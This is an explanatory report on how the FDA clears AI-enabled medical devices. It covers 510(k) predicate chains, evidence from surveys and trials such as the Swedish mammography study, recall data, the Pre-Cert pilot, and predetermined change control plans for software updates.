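The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. The committee answered that the process wasn't designed to do either. The FDA had sorted the devices on sale in 1976 into classes by type, without checking whether each one worked, so a new device could be cleared as equivalent to a predicate that nobody had evaluated. The committee concluded that the process could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness while the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. It recommended that the FDA collect the information needed to design a new process for class II devices, and that Congress then enact it.

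The committee didn't believe there was a public health crisis, and it thought that long use gave some confidence in the older devices. But the data on how devices performed after sale were too poor for anyone to say confidently how safe or effective the devices were.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, said the 510(k) process shouldn't be eliminated but that the agency was open to other ideas. The FDA planned to collect public comments and hold a meeting that September, and noted that a new framework might need an act of Congress, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of FDA 510(k) Process*. Stephen Ubl, president of AdvaMed, the main device lobby, called the Institute of Medicine report "a disservice to patients and the public health" and objected to replacing a working program with an "untried, unproven and unspecified"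 one, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Experts Say Medical Device Review System is Flawed* (2011).

Ubl was right that the committee hadn't specified an alternative, and the obvious one, giving every 510(k) device the FDA's most rigorous review, was too expensive. The agency spent about $800,000 on each rigorous review and cleared about 4,000 devices a year through the 510(k), so reviewing them all that way would have cost about $3.2 billion a year, not far below its whole budget at the time. David Challoner, who chaired the committee, suggested that better tracking of failures could replace much of the testing before sale. The idea was reasonable, but it depended on data that the committee said didn't exist. Congress never replaced the 510(k).

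### From broken wrists to breast cancer

Nobody designed the chains of predicates, and some link quite different devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third descended from devices without AI. For some blood-analysis and radiology devices, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology. The researchers saw this as a safety concern, though only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. The small number of recalls is mildly reassuring, but a program that misses too many tumors may never be recalled if nobody notices.

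A chain of predicates that leads back to a device without AI isn't always a problem. If a program measures the size of the heart on a scan, comparing it with a tool that a technician operates by hand for the same task seems sensible. The comparison is harder to defend when the task changes.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the ancestry of 98 computer-aided detection products in radiology, including programs that find, diagnose or prioritize possible problems on a scan. One line began in 2018 with OsteoDetect, a De Novo device that finds wrist fractures on X-rays. Three products cited OsteoDetect directly as a predicate, and two of them look for breast cancer. One of those two, Transpara, became the usual predicate for later breast cancer tools, and a prostate cancer tool also descends from it. In another branch, a program that detects a collapsed lung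 used a fracture detector as its predicate. Only four of OsteoDetect's descendants look for fractures.

The other line began with QuantX, which helps radiologists judge breast lesions. (Youssef and colleagues call it a mammography tool, but the FDA authorized it for MRI.) Its descendants include software for lung nodules on CT scans. Another descendant, EchoGo Pro, looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasounds, and its predicate was a program for breast ultrasounds.

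The FDA had some basis for accepting OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures, as the predicate for a breast cancer detector. When it granted OsteoDetect's De Novo request, it created a category for software that finds fractures, lesions or other disease-specific findings on medical images, and a breast cancer detector fits that description. The FDA could also require the maker to test the program on mammograms, so nobody had to assume that software able to read wrist images could also read mammograms. But then the breast cancer evidence has to be sufficient by itself, and the comparison with OsteoDetect mainly lets the company avoid the slower De Novo process. In 2024 the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo.

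Youssef and colleagues may also have judged the lines of predicates unevenly. They found no mismatches among the 67 triage programs, which move urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue and all descend from one stroke program, Viz.AI. Yet more than half weren't for the brain, so by the standard that makes a breast tool a poor match for a wrist tool, many should count as mismatches too.

Chains have become more consistent in one way. Of the 141 different predicates that companies cited for AI devices cleared in 2024, 91 were themselves AI devices. But 137 of the 141 had come through the 510(k) process, so the FDA had cleared them by comparing them with earlier devices. The other four had come through De Novo.

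### How small losses could add up

None of this shows that the later devices are less accurate, which neither study measured, but they could become so. In a 510(k), the FDA asks whether the new device is at least as good as the predicate. No study can prove that two programs are exactly equal, so somebody has to decide how much worse a result can look and still count as "as good."

As a hypothetical, suppose the first cancer detector in a line has a sensitivity of 90 percent, and each successor may fall 3 points below the device before it:

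| Device | Sensitivity | Gap from its predicate | Gap from the first device | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First device | 90% | – | – | 100 |
| First successor | 87% | 3 points | 3 points | 130 |
| Second successor | 84% | 3 points | 6 points | 160 |
| Third successor | 81% | 3 points | 9 points | 190 |
| Fourth successor | 78% | 3 points | 12 points | 220 |
| Fifth successor | 75% | 3 points | 15 points | 250 |

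Each device passes the comparison with its predicate, but the last one misses two and a half times as many cancers as the first. The median predicate for AI devices cleared in 2024 had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a line would reach its fifth successor in only about 11 years.

Whether a real line would fall this far depends on the test. Suppose the FDA required statistical evidence, at the usual level of confidence, that each device was less than 3 points worse than its predicate. A device that was truly 3 points worse would pass only about 1 time in 40, and five in a row would pass about 1 time in 100 million. If reviewers only checked that the two measured sensitivities were within 3 points, such a device would pass about half the time, and five in a row about 1 time in 32. A line can also improve, because companies compete on accuracy.

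Performance can also drift downward while reported scores stay the same. If two companies test on different collections of scans, a weaker program can match a stronger one's score of 90 percent because the tumors in its collection are easier to see.

The best protection is a requirement that doesn't depend on the predicate. Special controls can provide one because they apply to every device of a type. When the FDA authorized a new kind of continuous glucose monitor in 2018, it wrote minimum accuracy figures into the regulation. For example, it must be shown with statistical confidence that more than 87 percent of readings fall within 20 percent of the true blood value. A tenth-generation monitor has to meet the same figure as the first. Makers of triage software likewise often report that its sensitivity and specificity exceed a fixed goal of 80 percent. In the hypothetical line above, a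 floor of 80 percent would have stopped the fourth successor.

The FDA created a more general version in 2019, a pathway that lets companies meet published performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate. It started with simple, well-understood products such as urinary catheters and skin electrodes. Setting a fixed target for software that reads scans is harder, because the score depends heavily on which scans the testers choose.

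Many special controls contain no numbers. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA hadn't written special controls for the vast majority of class II device types. Without them, a company can choose which predicate to match. In the hypothetical, the maker of a sixth successor could cite the device with 75 percent sensitivity even if the original was still on sale.

### Computer-aided mammography

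Mammography software shows how the first product of a kind can set the terms for later ones, even after a demanding review. In 1998 the FDA gave premarket approval to R2 Technology's ImageChecker, which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for a second look after a radiologist had read it.

The early case for the software relied heavily on old images. *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) used past mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists judged that 115 of these had shown enough to call the woman back, and the software marked the right spot on 89. But a mark helps only if the radiologist believes it, and early systems put roughly two marks on a normal exam. A radiologist who screened 1,000 women therefore had to dismiss about 2,000 false marks to benefit from the few that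 pointed to cancers.

*Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001), an early study in actual practice, had favorable results. It followed 12,860 screenings at one center, where radiologists recorded their opinion before and after seeing the software's marks. With the software, radiologists found 49 cancers instead of 41, while the share of women called back rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent. The study had no separate comparison group, and radiologists who know a second look is coming may be less careful on the first.

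Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began paying extra for computer-aided detection in 2002, and use of the technology spread quickly before the large studies appeared.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues, 2007) covered about 429,000 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and the biopsy rate rose by about 20 percent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the increase could easily have been due to chance, and the rate of cancers found barely changed.

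*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues, 2015) examined about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings whether or not they used the software. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with it and 87.3 percent without, and was also lower with the software among radiologists who worked both ways. By then, most American screening mammograms involved computer-aided detection, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

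Neither study was randomized, so facilities or patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The software did better as a substitute for a second reader. In a British trial, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley, Gillan and colleagues, 2008), one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. That's useful in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, but American radiologists usually read alone, so the software had no second reader to replace.

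Medicare stopped paying separately for the software in 2017. In January 2020 the FDA moved this kind of software from class III to class II, which let new versions use the 510(k). Large studies had found little benefit from the software, but the legal test for class II is whether the FDA knows enough about a type of device to write adequate controls, and after two decades it knew a lot. The new controls require makers to show that the software improves readers' performance, which is stricter than showing that it marks the right spots.

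The change also meant that some products that had gone through PMA could serve as predicates. The FDA's order included software that finds nodules on chest X-rays, and all six detection-only products in Youssef and colleagues' study trace back to one such product, RapidScreen.

ImageChecker's approval established that the product's job was to mark spots for a radiologist, and that finding known cancers on stored images was reasonable early evidence that it worked. Medicare then paid for each use without asking whether women did better. After that, a competitor had little reason to run a large trial. It would have paid for the trial alone, Medicare would have paid it the same fee as everyone else, and a bad result could have ruined the product. The 510(k) process also discourages trials, because it gives no period of exclusive sales to the first company to do the research. If one company proves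 that its software saves lives, the next can cite that software as a predicate without running a trial.

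## What AI devices were tested on before clearance

Companies test AI devices before they file a 510(k). For software that reads medical images, FDA reviewers usually ask for one or both of two kinds of test.

A standalone test measures the software's accuracy on stored scans. The company establishes each patient's true diagnosis from a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of specialists. It reports the sensitivity and specificity, and often the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one. Reviewers often accept a standalone test for triage software.

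Software that marks or diagnoses tumors usually needs a reader study as well. Often a dozen or more radiologists read the same few hundred scans with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they don't remember the scans, and the company has to show that they did better with it.

Both kinds of test use a much higher share of sick patients than a clinic would see. Of 300 women who come for a routine mammogram, perhaps one or two have breast cancer, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. If the company instead picks 100 scans with cancer and the software finds 90, its true sensitivity is probably between 83 and 95 percent. But the radiologists in the test know to expect many cancers, which they wouldn't at work.

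### The guidance the FDA withdrew

Until January 2026 the FDA also had a general guidance on evaluating this kind of software, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), which it had adopted from an international group of regulators. The regulators set three questions for developers:

1. Is there a real connection between the software's output and the disease?
2. Does the software turn its input into accurate and reliable output?
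3. Does using that output achieve its purpose, in the patients it's meant for, during ordinary care?

A developer could follow the guidance without running a new trial, even though the third question seems to require outcome evidence. The regulators defined a meaningful result as a positive effect on somebody's health, but they included outcomes related to diagnosis. Developers could also use existing data, even from a study of a different use, if they could justify the comparison.

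The FDA withdrew the document on January 6, 2026, according to its list of *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*, the same day it loosened its policy on decision support. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, thought the withdrawal fit the agency's recent relaxation of its digital health rules. The withdrawal changed little legally, because the FDA had written in the preface that the guidance didn't alter what companies had to submit. But developers lost a plain FDA statement that every program of this kind needs clinical validation. The discussion paper on generative AI doesn't replace that statement, since the paper covers only some products and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance.

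### Three surveys of the public record

Outsiders have to rely on what the FDA publishes to learn what companies submitted. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the agency's decision summaries for 691 devices and recorded the type of study, the number of patients and the results. They also searched journals for research on each device. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) did much the same for 903 devices and noted whether each summary reported a clinical performance study, which tests how well a device works on patients or their data.

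Abulibdeh and colleagues instead used a program to pull trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked the registrations by hand, and then searched for published results.

| | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691 | 903 | 1,357 |
| Authorized up to | July 2023 | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| Evidence on record | 368 with a stated study design | 505 with a clinical performance study | 34 with a registered trial |
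| Known to be prospective | 53 | 53 | 30 |
| Randomized | 6 | 12 | Not given |
| Patient outcomes | 3 | Not counted | 3 |
| Devices recalled | 40 | 43 | Not counted |

A prospective study follows patients from the start of the test, while a retrospective one uses existing records or scans. Most of the studies that gave their timing were retrospective. In 218 of the summaries that Windecker and colleagues read, the company stated that it had done no clinical performance study, and in another 180 it didn't say whether it had. Of the 505 summaries that reported a study, half left out the design and only 183 gave the sensitivity.

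The studies also tended to be small. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 patients, and one study had five. Only 31 of the 691 summaries described the patients' demographic makeup, so a doctor often can't find out whether anyone tested a program on patients like hers. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues found prospective validation cited for fewer than one in five of 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*.

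### What the counts miss

All three teams started from the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list with links to the summaries. The agency warns that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so a company may have done a study that its summary doesn't mention. In the survey of 903 devices, 180 companies didn't say whether they had done a clinical study. The share of devices with one is 56 percent if none of those companies did a study and 76 percent if all of them did. Another 218 companies said they had done none, which is stronger evidence than an omission.

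Some of those companies may not have needed a clinical study, though. About a quarter of the 903 devices combine software with equipment, and the FDA's list includes MRI scanners and ultrasound machines. If a scanner uses AI to produce the same picture faster, engineering tests and some sample images may be enough. The lack of a clinical study matters less for such a scanner than for a tumor detector, but the surveys count both the same way.

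The figure of 34 is almost certainly too low a count of prospective testing. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective studies in a list that was a third shorter and ended 15 months earlier. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link a trial to a device only if the trial was registered and its registration number appeared on the FDA's page, which leaves out most trials that began after clearance and probably many foreign ones. They also describe all 34 trials as prospective, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

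Two of the teams each found three devices with patient outcomes, but the matching counts mostly don't confirm each other because the teams used different sources and definitions. Lin and colleagues looked in the FDA's summaries and accepted vital signs as an outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at the main measure of each registered trial and accepted only outcomes such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. They did not count deaths recorded as a secondary result.

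Even if the search had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, only about 30 of the 1,357 devices, or roughly 2 percent, would have had one.

### Recalls

If thin testing lets bad devices through, devices with little testing should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, and often the company fixes the software or adds a warning instead. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

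Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, measured how long each of the 903 devices from the earlier survey lasted before any recall. Companies recalled 43, half of them within 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| Company stated there was none | 218 | 7.8% |
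| Summary didn't say | 180 | 7.2% |

Most of that threefold difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device that combines software with equipment, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study (range 1.2 to 12.7 percent) and 4.9 percent without one (1.6 to 16.8 percent). The two ranges almost completely overlap. Their main finding is that devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. They had decided to count an effect as real if it was at least 80 percent likely to point in a given direction, which is a fairly low threshold.

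Whether a device included hardware mattered much more. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of the devices that were only software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, which could explain a lot of what they found. They report that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Large public companies make scanners, which have many parts that can fail, and a new model of scanner may not need a clinical study. Devices without clinical studies would then have more recalls even if clinical studies didn't prevent any.

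The reasons for the recalls fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues list low battery life, faulty locks, and lubricating grease that left spots on head scans, none of which a trial of the AI would have caught. Some software faults were much more serious. One underestimated a radiation dose, and another could bring up a different patient's scan for comparison.

Lin and colleagues point out that AI devices have had fewer recalls than other 510(k) devices, but a missed tumor rarely leads to a recall. The researchers found 489 reports of problems with 36 devices, including one death, and think such reports often leave out diagnostic errors.

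### An eye test without a doctor

Two products had better evidence. One was IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. It was the first device the FDA authorized to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image, so its maker couldn't rely on a doctor to catch mistakes, and it had no predicate.

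Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after a short training. Specialists at a reading center used more detailed images of the same eyes to decide who had retinopathy. The researchers set targets of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity in advance.

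Results from 819 people could be analyzed. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87 percent) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621 (90 percent). The FDA granted the De Novo request in April 2018.

This is still evidence of accuracy, but it's far more convincing than a test on stored images because the patients, staff and cameras were like those in everyday use. The surveys by Lin, Windecker and their colleagues probably include it among the prospective studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues would have counted it, at most, as one of their accuracy trials.

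### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial in Sweden went further and compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

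The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Either the screening missed them or they grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. Because the software saves work, the researchers designed the trial to show that screening with AI wasn't meaningfully worse. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

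| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, though the difference could be due to chance, and did not have more false alarms. These are very good results for a system that needs much less of radiologists' time.

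The third row needs some explanation. The researchers assigned women at random to two groups of nearly equal size, so the groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in their group afterward. Some of the other 65 are probably slow cancers that would have appeared later, and those women may gain from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. Both kinds raise sensitivity, and it would take years of further follow-up to tell how many there are of each.

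The three surveys almost certainly left this trial out, even though the FDA has cleared Transpara, the breast cancer program whose predicate was a wrist fracture detector. Lin, Windecker and their colleagues mostly recorded what companies had reported by the time of clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the trial's early results in their introduction, but their breakdown lists no trial conducted in a single foreign country and only one with an unknown location. They also might not have accepted interval cancers as a patient-centered outcome. If they had counted the trial, their total would have risen from three to four.

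### The case that accuracy is enough

The main argument for requiring less proof from software makers is that software's benefit may lie in accurate information about the patient, and what happens to the patient afterward depends on the other tests and treatments available. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the EU's member states, made this argument in its *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020). EU law already treats laboratory tests this way, which seems reasonable for them because a company that sells a potassium test shouldn't have to prove that measuring potassium saves lives.

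The argument works best for a device like IDx-DR. Older trials had shown that laser treatment prevents much of the blindness from retinopathy. Doctors already recommended regular eye exams, but many people with diabetes didn't get them. An accurate test in a doctor's office supplies the one missing step, and researchers had already tested the others.

Even then, patients have to act on the result. Wolf, Channa, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomized 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone assigned to an AI exam at a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22 percent of those given an ordinary referral to an eye doctor got an exam. But only 64 percent of the patients the AI flagged went on to see a specialist.

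The chain is weaker for the software that looks for cardiac amyloidosis in ECGs. A drug called tafamidis helps with the most common form of the disease. In *Tafamidis Treatment for Patients with Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* (2018), Maurer and colleagues found that about 30 percent of patients on the drug died within 30 months, against 43 percent on a placebo. But all of those patients had a history of heart failure. Software that reads every ECG in a hospital would also find people who feel fine, and the trial provides little evidence of how much the drug would help them. Even perfectly accurate software could therefore have an unknown benefit.

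A program's accuracy can also make no difference because of how people work, as happened with the older mammography software. A company can't discover that by running its program on stored images.

### Results that don't travel or don't last

Another argument for requiring less evidence is that a trial shows only how software performed in one place. Windecker and colleagues explain that a model, such as Epic's sepsis model, which now needs local training, can lose accuracy when the mix of patients changes or a hospital replaces its scanners. The Swedish trial doesn't establish what would happen at an American hospital, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

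This is even more of a problem for a test on 300 stored scans. The natural response is to add checks at each hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep a list of approved AI tools, as they do for drugs, and track how each one performs on their own patients.

The objection that trials outlast the software is harder to answer. The Swedish researchers began enrolling women in April 2021 and published their full results almost five years later, by which time Transpara's maker had released newer versions. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

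The Swedish trial tested a way of organizing screening as much as it tested a program, so most of its result should carry over to a newer version that does at least as well on the same mammograms. Regulators use similar reasoning for flu vaccines, which manufacturers update without running a new trial each time to see whether fewer people get sick.

Also, some outcomes don't take years to measure. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, ran a randomized trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and about 16,000 hospital patients. In one group, software warned the doctors when a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in that group had died, against 4.3 percent in the other. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it would be good to repeat the trial. But it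 measured deaths, and took less time than many companies take to replace their software. Such a short trial won't work for cancer screening, where the benefits take years to appear.

### Evidence in stages

Critics of the current system mostly don't ask for an outcome trial before every clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages:

| Stage | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
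| Before clearance | Test on varied stored data and report who the patients were |
| Around clearance | Run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care, focused on safety and ease of use |
| After clearance | Run a trial at several centers with at least 2,000 patients, measuring patient outcomes |

The general idea is sensible, but the numbers aren't well chosen. The defense of 500 rests partly on the fact that most current trials are smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. The number that matters is how many patients have the disease or the outcome. The IDx-DR trial was large enough with 819 people because almost a quarter of them had retinopathy. At the rates in the Swedish trial, 2,000 women would have had three or four interval cancers, too few to draw any conclusion from. For patients in intensive care, though, 2,000 might be plenty.

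The last stage also needs a way to make companies finish their trials. The FDA already approves some drugs early on the basis of a substitute measure, on the condition that the company confirms the benefit later. Companies were often slow to do so, and in 2022 Congress gave the agency more power to make them start the confirmatory trial before approval. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances for AI devices lapse unless the company produces confirmatory data. A company that delayed its trial would then lose the right to sell the device, which it can now sell indefinitely without running one. Abulibdeh and colleagues would add pressure by having Medicare and private insurers base payment on proven benefit, not just on FDA clearance.

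## Approving a company or a plan of changes instead of each version

A trial or a 510(k) covers one version of a device, but software companies keep releasing new versions. Since 2017 the FDA has tried two alternatives to reviewing each one. It first tested certifying the company that writes the software, and it now approves some changes before the company makes them.

### When an update needs a new 510(k)

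Under federal regulations, the maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to its intended use or any change, including an improvement, that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device." The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the application.

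The company itself first judges whether a change needs a submission. If it decides the change is too small to need one, it only has to document the change in its own records.

Mintz explains why reviewing each version suits hardware better than software. Redesigning a machine takes a lot of engineering, so manufacturers often save up several improvements for one new model. Software developers can write, test and release a significant change quickly. At the median 510(k) review time of 151 days, a company that retrained its model every three months and filed each time would have a second version ready before the FDA had cleared the first.

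Companies can use a shorter form, the Special 510(k), for some changes to their own devices, but they still have to file for each significant change. Of the 159 AI devices cleared in 2024, 20 were cleared through this form.

Healthcare Dive reported in 2024 that AI devices have usually been "locked," meaning that the algorithm can't adapt on its own after sale. Locking makes it clear what the FDA reviewed. But a locked model can get worse as patients and scanners change, and the company may have to wait months to release a fix.

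### Certifying the company

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert. Applied Clinical Trials describes its most unusual feature as appraising the developer instead of looking at one product in isolation. More than 100 companies applied and the FDA chose nine, which RAPS lists as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. (The number wasn't arbitrary. An agency that wants the same information from ten or more parties needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.)

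The model had four steps, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022):

1. The FDA would appraise the company's culture of quality and organizational excellence.
2. It would decide whether a particular product from that company needed review before sale at all.
3. If so, the product would get a streamlined review.
4. The company would track how the product performed in use.

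Brendan O'Leary, an FDA official, said the vision was to "replace an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous."

FDA staff made two-day visits to the companies and later did some appraisals remotely. They looked at how each company tested its code, handled complaints and released fixes, and they collected 250 possible performance measures, such as the number of defects and the number of updates a company had to withdraw.

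Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA in 2018 and again in 2019, questioning whether the agency had the legal authority for the program and whether patients would still be protected.

### Why the pilot ended

In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA largely agreed with the senators about the law. It concluded that the approach wasn't practical under its current authority and that a new system would need legislation.

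The FDA had run into several obstacles in the pilot. It couldn't require the companies to hand over anything that existing law didn't already require. It could formally apply the approach only to De Novo requests, so few products were available to test it on. And because De Novo controls bind every later device of the same type, rules written for one of the nine companies would have applied to competitors that had never joined the pilot.

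The tests also raised doubts about the idea of certifying companies. FDA staff took old submissions and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. A simple statement that the company was certified could work, and so could a detailed report, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered. The early appraisals didn't use criteria set in advance, and their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

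The FDA found that an appraisal couldn't replace a review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also wasn't yet ready to say which low-risk devices could be sold on the basis of an appraisal alone. Legislation could remove the legal obstacles but couldn't solve this problem.

In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues that the idea still deserves another try, with more support from Congress. One difficulty is that companies change. Google bought Fitbit during the pilot, and Pear went bankrupt in 2023 and sold its products to other firms. A product's clearance can pass to a new owner, but it's hard to see how a certificate for a company's culture could be transferred.

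### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA had proposed a narrower idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without filing again.

Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product cleared by promising to improve it. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may set performance requirements and require the company to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

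Congress also limited which version of a device competitors can use as a predicate. They can use the version that the FDA reviewed, but not one that the company changed under its plan. This keeps unreviewed updates out of the chains of predicates. If a company raises its software's sensitivity from 85 to 92 percent under a plan, a competitor therefore still has to match only 85 percent, unless the updated version later gets its own clearance.

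The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes, explains the reason for each, and says how often it expects to update. It also has to say whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every customer will get the same version.
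- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It has to fix the passing score in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it still specifies when a change needs a new submission.

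A plan can cover software that retrains itself, though the FDA suggests limiting how much it can change. It can also cover tuning the software to each hospital's patients, a practice Epic now advises for its sepsis model.

### Retraining on new X-ray machines

Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which can end up in a lung, and moves any it flags up the radiologist's queue. (The FDA uses a similar product as an example.) The FDA cleared the software for one manufacturer's machines, with a sensitivity of 85 percent. The company plans to retrain it to work on machines from two other manufacturers as well.

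For each new make of machine, the plan calls for 200 X-rays with misplaced tubes, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists decide where each tube really is. To pass, the software must have a sensitivity whose 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above 80 percent. If it finds 176 of the 200 misplaced tubes, its measured sensitivity is 88 percent and the interval goes down to about 83, so it passes. If it found 35 of only 40, the interval would go down to about 74 and it would fail, despite nearly the same measured sensitivity.

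The company also has to test the model on the old machines, because it can get worse on familiar images as it learns new ones. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the version it replaces. The comparison with the original matters most, because it keeps small losses from adding up over successive updates, as they can in a chain of predicates.

| What the company wants to do | What happens |
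|---|---|
| Release the retrained model for the two new makes after it passes | The plan covers it, with updated labeling |
| Release it after one radiologist, not three, judged the test X-rays | Probably a new 510(k), because the company didn't follow its protocol |
| Release it although it failed the test | Not allowed under the plan; the company must record the failure |
| Add a feature that detects collapsed lungs, tested just as thoroughly | New 510(k), because the feature isn't in the plan |
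| Use CT scans instead of X-rays | Probably a new 510(k), because the plan doesn't mention them |
| Correct a spelling mistake in a menu | No submission, with or without a plan |

The FDA gives an example similar to the second row. A company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method for deciding the right answers, so it needs a new submission. That method affects the score, so a company that could change it afterward could get almost any version to pass.

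A device that departs from its plan of changes is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop sales.

### Few companies have used them

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a plan of changes mentioned in their public summaries. Radiology had the most, with 15, but it also had by far the most devices, and only 12 percent of them had a plan, compared with 30 percent of the others (13 of 43).

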